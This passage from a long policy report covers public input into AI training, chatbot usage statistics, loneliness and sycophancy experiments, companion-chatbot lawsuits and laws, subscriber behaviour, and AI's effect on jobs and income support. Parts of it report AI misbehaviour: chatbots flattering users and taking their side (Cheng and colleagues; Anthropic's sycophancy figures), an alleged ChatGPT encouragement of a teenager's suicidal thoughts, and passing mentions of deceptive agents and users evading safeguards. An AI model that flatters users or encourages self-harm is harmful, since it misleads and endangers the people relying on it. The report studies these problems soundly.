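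The description of the owner seems to matter much more than the name of the sponsor. In August 2025, after the federal government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant ownership stake in a private company, though 43% favoured the Intel deal. Another survey that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), found 62% support for a government stake in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money.

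To a respondent, "a fund owned by the American public" sounds like a personal benefit, while "the federal government" suggests politicians running a business. The political research firm Blue Rose Research (2026) concluded from its own polling that voters want the government to protect them rather than run the industry. Sanders's supporters can fairly say that sharing AI profits is popular, but his 69% figure is weak evidence that people want officials to control the companies.

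### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into technology, tried using the public's answers to train a model. Anthropic already trained its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles written by its staff. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles, then compares pairs of answers to decide which fits them better. Those comparisons are used as the reward in further training. The experiment replaced the staff's list with one drawn from the public.

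For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers selected people who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and could add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied a few initial statements and removed hateful, irrelevant or repetitive contributions.

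Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each, so nobody voted on more than a small part of the whole. Polis sorted them into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then favoured statements that both groups supported, using a score that is roughly

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose 70% of group A and 70% of group B agree with one statement, while everyone in group A and 40% of group B agree with another. If the groups are the same size, average support is 70% for both statements, but multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives the first a score of 0.49 and the second 0.40. Multiplying keeps an enthusiastic group from outweighing a reluctant one.

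The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers. A statement that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, for example, became an instruction to choose the more accessible response. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

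Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine of the social categories tested, including disability, and the two models reflected similar political views. Because there was only one model of each kind, some of the difference in bias could be ordinary variation between training runs. The experiment still showed that a company can turn public input into training rules without making a model noticeably less capable.

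The process was a limited form of deliberation, because participants read one another's statements but did not discuss them or hear from experts. The consensus score also left out the most divisive subjects. A chatbot still has to respond when a user raises one of these, so the company decided how it should respond.

### Later exercises

Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. The experiment therefore had a small effect on a commercial product, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

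Other companies have also sought public input. Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. OpenAI paid for ten outside experiments in collecting public input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible answers from a model, and compared their preferences with its rules for model behaviour. It changed some rules where people disagreed with them and rejected other changes.

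Governments have held more traditional assemblies. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations on European AI policy. None of these exercises, public or private, obliged anyone to follow the participants' advice.

### Objections to citizens' panels

Some questions in AI governance are mainly about values, such as how large a chance of disaster would be acceptable in return for faster medical research. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would have to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk in this way. Engineers have no special authority on that trade-off, and a citizens' panel could learn enough about it in a few weekends to give useful advice. Critics may say that ordinary people know too little about AI, and *What does the public think about AI?*, a GovAI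 review of American and British research, finds that familiarity with the technology is growing but still uneven. A panel would indeed be a bad way to find out whether a monitor can catch a deceptive agent.

Small panels can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a random panel of 60 includes none of its members is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Organisers can set quotas for some groups, and a larger online exercise is more likely to include them but usually allows less discussion. Neither makes up for recruiting in only one country. Anthropic's participants were all American, although people all over the world use its models and, according to the Ipsos survey, see AI quite differently.

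A more serious problem is that companies usually choose the question. Anthropic asked the public how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to release a powerful model, how to use one internally or how much evidence of safety to publish. The answers therefore could not have restrained the company where its commercial interests are strongest. An independent organiser could set the agenda instead. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of randomly selected citizens chooses the subjects for assemblies that advise the regional parliament.

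Even a well-run panel may have no effect if nobody has to act on its advice. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected or weakened several of them. Making such advice binding would give a lot of power to people whom voters can't remove. The parliament in German-speaking Belgium only has to debate each recommendation and explain any rejection. AI companies could accept the same duty now, much as Meta already has to respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations. A company could still refuse to delay a profitable model, but it would have to give the public its reasons.

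## Records, experiments and surveys of chatbot use

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac, but the companies' products keep gaining users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products each week. Users could pressure the companies by leaving, but they are unlikely to leave over a harm they enjoy or don't notice.

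### What people ask ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. Software removed personal details, and a language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

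The sample excluded business accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. Some of these exclusions probably hide sensitive use. Lawmakers worry most about teenagers, for example, and people may well delete conversations in which they told a chatbot something painful.

Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, although their number more than tripled. By mid-2025, practical guidance (including tutoring, how-to advice and health questions) made up about 29% of messages, while writing and information-seeking made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play.

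The company's records contradicted a 2025 analysis by Marc Zao-Sanders, which used examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. People are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet, so the records are better evidence of ordinary use.

OpenAI has since published monthly figures, based on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026) analysed them in detail in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

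| Share of ChatGPT messages on individual accounts | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The share of ChatGPT use that is for work has fallen within OpenAI's current data series, to 32.2% in September 2026. The 27% reported for June 2025 isn't comparable, because OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably understate business and technical use, because they leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

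Claude's users differ from those of other chatbots, and Anthropic classifies their conversations differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, filtered to avoid counting the same user repeatedly. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Relationship advice therefore made up about 0.7% of all the conversations.

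These categories are rather arbitrary. OpenAI's system might count a request to soften an angry message to a sister as writing, even if the user mainly wanted advice about the quarrel, so the 1.9% figure probably understates how often people use ChatGPT for personal matters.

### A four-week trial

Usage records can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may simply use them more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

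Each person got one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three tasks, which made nine groups. Some people could discuss anything, some received a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), and others received a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The table gives the main regression coefficients. A positive number means more of the outcome in the column heading. The loneliness scale ran from 1 to 4, the scale for socialising with people from 0 to 5, and the other two from 1 to 5.

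| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against free choice | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily use (correlation only) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

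The differences between the versions are tiny. Participants' loneliness averaged 2.22 at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so a change of 0.04 is about 5% of a standard deviation. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users, and those who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less than comparable text users.

The last row is the weakest evidence, although it attracts the most attention. Fang and colleagues chose which chatbot people used but did not control how long they used it. Heavy use might make people lonely, loneliness might lead to heavy use, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both.

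The comparisons between versions control for the time people spent, but the version affected that time. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, controlling for time removes part of that harm from the comparison.

Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. It is fairly good evidence that a few minutes a day with ChatGPT does not quickly transform most people's social lives. It provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours, since even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

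### Chatbots that take the user's side

Flattery has larger effects, at least in the short term. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise its user too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these people were in the wrong, but on average the models responded that the person was not at fault in 51% of cases.

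Two randomised experiments followed. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed. They read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not to.

| Effect of the flattering version, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
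|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These effects are causal because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots. People also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments measured what people intended to do just after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, although a chatbot that had heard only one side probably could not have known that.

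Companies can reduce chatbot sycophancy when they try. In its 2026 study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then wrote training examples based on the ways people push back, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new examples contributed, because many other things changed between the models. It also used one of its own models to judge sycophancy.

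### A small share of a very large number

Emotional use of chatbots looks rare in companies' records but fairly common in surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, 64% said they used chatbots, about three in ten said they used them daily, and 12% said they had turned to one for emotional support or advice. Cheng and colleagues cite another survey in which 30% of teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of with people.

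Both kinds of evidence can be right, because the records count messages and the surveys count people. If a teenager asks 99 questions about homework and one about a break-up, only 1% of those messages are emotional, but a survey can count the teenager as someone who uses chatbots for emotional support. The surveys also cover an age group that OpenAI's records leave out. However, survey answers depend on memory and honesty, and pollsters define emotional support and serious conversations in different ways.

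Even a small share of ChatGPT's messages is a lot. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 25.7 each. If today's users send as many, and 1.9% still concern relationships or personal reflection, the weekly total is

1.2 billion × 25.7 × 0.019 ≈ 590 million messages.

The number of people who send these messages is much less certain. It would be 59 million if each person sent ten messages, and about 12 million if each sent 50. OpenAI could work out the number from its records.

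In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million people a week. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their distress, since any group that large includes many people in crisis. But if it responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 18,000 people a week. A trial with 981 participants would include only one or two people in this group, even if the researchers recruited without screening anyone out, so a reassuring average result can't settle how chatbot use affects them.

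### Lawsuits, an inquiry and new laws

Bereaved families have taken companies to court. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

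The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its rules and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November.

The companies changed their products while these cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Press coverage and pressure from officials probably contributed to these changes too. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal documents, but a settlement often keeps them from the public.

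In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission was using its power to study an industry, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. This power is unusually useful here because it lets the commission obtain records that companies seldom publish.

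California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone an operator injures by breaking the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report to the state how often they refer users to crisis services.

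New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The procedure matters more than the reminders, because a reminder every three hours would almost certainly never have appeared in the MIT trial, and Cheng's participants changed their minds within eight rounds of conversation.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which covers big online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, have it independently audited and give outsiders access to data. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT,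 Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. It isn't yet clear how far these duties will extend to conversations that never search the web, such as one about someone's marriage.

### Adult choice and a duty of care

Sam Altman has defended treating adult users like adults, which in his view includes letting them choose a warmer or more permissive chatbot. A serious argument for this is that some people might have nobody to ask if fear of lawsuits made companies refuse every conversation about depression or debt. Anthropic reports that some people told Claude they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The average effects in the MIT trial also don't justify treating every adult as vulnerable.

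Supporters of a duty of care reply that a company should have to prevent harm it can foresee, even if the user accepted its terms. Flattery is a good example, because the user can't easily recognise it. Someone who gives a chatbot their own account of a quarrel has no neutral answer to compare its reply with. Cheng's participants preferred and trusted the version that gave them worse advice, so competition for customers could add to the problem.

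In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many people wanted the older model back that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Customers influenced the company's decision, but they were asking for a model with a known tendency to flatter.

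Adults can reasonably decide what to discuss with a chatbot, including subjects other people find distasteful. But they can't test it for flattery or learn how it handles a crisis until they are in one, so the case for a legal duty is strongest for hidden defects like these. A duty limited to such defects would leave most choices with the user.

Children need more protection, but a company has to know which users are children. Checking identity documents creates a privacy risk for everyone, and guessing ages from behaviour produces mistakes. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to banning minors from chatbots.

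### Customers who leave easily

Chatbot subscribers often cancel within a year. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. By April 2026, only 2.9% of them had ever paid for a major AI service, according to Lisa's *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (2026) and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). A year after first paying, about 45% of OpenAI's customers were still subscribed, compared with 33% of xAI's, 30% of Anthropic's and 25% of Google's. Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70%.

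Subscribers are very sensitive to price and quality. Economists estimated that a 10% price rise would lose 46% of paying users. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who switched to it or resubscribed rose by about 25% that month, 凤凰网 reports. Some of this switching is between services people already pay for, because heavy users often hold several subscriptions.

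Customers who leave this easily could in principle punish a company for reckless behaviour. The clearest attempt so far came at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were almost four times the previous day's, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against domestic surveillance. Employees and commentators had also objected, so it is unclear how much the uninstalls contributed to the change.

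ChatGPT kept growing despite the protest. By June the app had a billion monthly users by Sensor Tower's count, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That month, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT was losing market share to Google's Gemini. This looks more like ordinary competition than the effect of a boycott, since Google also sells AI to the military.

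A longer campaign, QuitGPT, asks people to delete ChatGPT because of OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it as youth-led. The campaign has also criticised political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By June it claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). This figure comes from the campaign itself, and some people who pledged may not have cancelled.

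The 700,000 people who signed equal about 0.06% of the 1.2 billion weekly users. But 2.9% of the 174 million consumers in the Harvard study is about 5 million people, and 700,000 would be 14% of them. Most signers were probably not paying customers, and some were surely outside the United States. Still, a campaign that persuaded subscribers to cancel would need far fewer people than one aimed at everybody. Free users matter more than they used to because OpenAI now sells advertising on its Free and Go plans, but each is presumably worth much less than a subscriber.

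Boycotts are better suited to a visible decision, such as a military contract, than to safety. Customers don't see how a company uses its models internally, and METR deliberately avoided saying which of the four companies it assessed had the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants to reward the safest company therefore has little information about which one it is. Avoiding the industry altogether means using a public model such as Apertus, which is much less capable.

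### Who can study the conversations

Nearly everything known about the content of conversations comes from the companies. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations. The companies do not control such collections, but people who share their chats with researchers are unlikely to be typical, especially on embarrassing subjects.

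Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that the company ran that year with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations per team, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, mostly because they described how users had got around its safeguards.

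That is an improvement, though the researchers still depended on Anthropic's sample and on Claude's reading of it. Claude can also mislead researchers if they ask it to identify a problem in every conversation, because it will find one, however trivial. Anthropic deleted the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

The pilot also took a single snapshot, so it couldn't follow anyone over time. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections before allowing that. But researchers need such data to answer the main open question, whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people become heavy users. Volunteers could let an outside team link their usage records to regular questionnaires for a year or more, and the team could randomly offer some of them a less flattering chatbot or a daily time limit. Only the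 companies can currently run such a study on ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude, and they would have to accept in advance that an outsider might publish results that reflect badly on them.

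## Income support for AI-driven job loss, in proposals and in trials

Job applicants can't opt out of an employer's decision to use AI instead of hiring. AI companies, politicians and economists have proposed several ways to support people who miss out on work this way. How soon anyone will need that support depends on how AI is affecting employment, which economists disagree about.

### Whether AI is already reducing employment

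Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two of them. In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade.

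The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so the paper found no sign of economy-wide job loss.

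Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that one in five young people lost their work. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

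Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT's release, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them, which is the most suggestive evidence of AI's role. That distinction relies on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. In *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, the advocacy group TechEquity warns against relying on AI companies' data alone. The employment figures here come from ADP, which limits the problem.

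The Danish study is the most direct challenge to blaming AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching, in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users had done no better or worse than similar non-users. Any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2%. Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations had also declined, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible.

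If AI were causing the decline, the firms that use it most would probably cut back first. But the study doesn't settle whether AI is the cause. A firm may stop recruiting juniors before it has adopted much AI because it expects to need fewer of them, and a firm that never adopts AI may shrink because it loses customers to one that did. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

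The Budget Lab at Yale studies the whole American workforce. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the most at-risk occupations. After 33 months, they found broad stability. The lab's October 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and can struggle without noticeably changing the national figures.

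Studies of new graduates conflict more. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, the most exposed graduates had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among all recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

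Both findings could be right. An average for all graduates can obscure poor outcomes in a few subjects, and a graduate who settles for badly paid work still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison years also include much of the period when the gap in the payroll data was opening.

Other American evidence also points to slow hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people were taking longer to find work, not because they were losing jobs faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain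 some of the shortfall. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses national survey data in which young people in exposed jobs fell behind other workers, but their absolute number hardly changed.

It is therefore fairly clear that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but it is unclear how much of this AI has caused. Layoffs may come later. Goldman Sachs expects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and that companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts (Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, but he expects painful changes over years or decades, with lower pay for many of the people affected.

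### What each plan would pay, and when

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), published alongside Amodei's June essay, links each policy to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would prepare for trouble and help people change jobs. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would consider permanent redistribution, such as a universal basic income, though Anthropic isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

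The top threshold is vague. Gizmodo pointed out that the highest US unemployment rate of the twentieth century was 25%, in 1933. Read literally, the threshold would keep the country in the middle tier even with a fifth of its workers unemployed.

| Measure | What it provides | When it pays | Would it help a graduate who was never hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Some or all of the difference between an old and a new wage, for a limited time | When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | No |
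| Retention incentive | A tax credit for the employer | When a company adopts AI but moves workers to new roles | No |
| Longer unemployment insurance | Part of the old wage | After a job loss, for longer when unemployment is high | Usually not |
| Basic needs relief | Monthly payments | When benefits run out or a long job search fails, at about 10% unemployment | Yes |
| Universal capital account | Investments in the person's name | When the owner needs money for retraining, moving or similar costs | Yes, if the account has had time to grow |
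| Universal basic income | The same regular cash payment for everyone | From the day it starts; Anthropic would consider it only in the top tier | Yes |
| Public wealth fund | A share of investment returns | Once the fund is large enough | Yes, if it pays dividends |

Most of the early measures would help people who have a job or have just lost one. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, as the payroll records suggest, the plan would reach many of them late. Wage insurance wouldn't help a graduate with no previous wage, and basic needs relief for graduates who can't find work would start only in the middle tier. Anthropic would offer young adults capital accounts before then. When it released Amodei's essay, it also promised $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers, but this can help only a small number of them.

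Official statistics can have the same gap. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* dashboard (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, but people who have never worked usually can't claim. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI and also positions they left unfilled because of it, which may be the more useful figure.

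Amodei describes wage insurance that covers the whole difference between a worker's old pay and the lower pay of a new job. An earlier US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, for up to two years, to people aged 50 or over. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Anthropic cites research suggesting that wage insurance in the United States got people back to work and paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. It also cites less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance suits an economy with plenty of lower-paid jobs, but it gives nothing to people who can't find any job.

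Retention incentives have a different weakness, because a company could claim the credit for workers it would have kept anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that they can also prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, would change the tax rules instead, according to a collection of outside ideas that Anthropic published. A business can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but faces restrictions on deducting the cost of training staff. Removing those restrictions would make training cheaper without requiring officials to judge which jobs a company had saved.

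Capital accounts would build up slowly. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic proposes making these accounts permanent and gradually extending them to all working-age adults. At 4% a year above inflation, a single deposit of $1,000 would be worth about $2,000 after 18 years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

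OpenAI's proposals, from April 2026, are broader and less detailed about timing. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company suggested a nationally managed wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, and trials of a 32-hour week. Cabili (2026), in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, adds that the plan includes automatic triggers for safety-net benefits. OpenAI offered these ideas as a starting point for debate. Automatic triggers are a good idea because Congress has often had to pass emergency extensions of unemployment insurance after a recession has begun.

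### Cash or jobs

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, thinks the emphasis on cash is mistaken. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that a tight job market lets workers turn down bad offers and ask for better pay, whereas cash payments leave them with little bargaining power if nobody is hiring.

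An essay in Democracy Journal similarly objects to spending all the revenue from AI on equal payments, because a surgeon would receive as much as a dismissed call-centre worker. Anthropic partly agrees, since its top tier includes much more public investment in jobs such as teaching and care.

Supporters of equal payments can answer that officials would have to decide who had lost work because of AI, and often couldn't tell. Even payroll studies with millions of records can't establish this. A universal payment avoids that problem and also reaches people who care for relatives without pay. But public jobs meet needs that cash may not, such as staffing a nursing home in a poor county, and give people who want to work the chance to do so. Which approach is better depends partly on how many jobs disappear. Governments could plausibly create work for a few million people, but finding useful jobs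 for forty million in a couple of years would be much harder.

### Two sums

A universal basic income of $1,000 a month would be extremely expensive. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the yearly cost would be

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion.

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payment's gross cost would be more than 60% of federal revenue. The net cost would be lower, because the payment could replace some existing benefits and well-paid people could return their $12,000 through higher taxes, but it would still require a very large tax increase. The same $3.24 trillion would pay 54 million people $60,000 a year each, so Sperling's side of the argument can't be dismissed on cost.

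A public wealth fund looks cheaper because it pays out only its returns, but somebody has to fill it first. To give each adult $1,000 a year (not a month) from a 4% return, the fund would need

270 million × $1,000 ÷ 0.04 = $6.75 trillion.

That is more than three times Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world at roughly $2 trillion. The 4% also has to be on top of inflation, or the dividend will gradually lose value.

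The 5% stakes that Altman has reportedly suggested would fill such a fund only if the leading AI companies were together worth $135 trillion, roughly twice the value of the whole US stock market. With the 50% stakes that Sanders wants, the companies would need to be worth $13.5 trillion. A fund could start smaller and reinvest its returns, but it would then pay little during the years when workers might need it most.

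### What to tax

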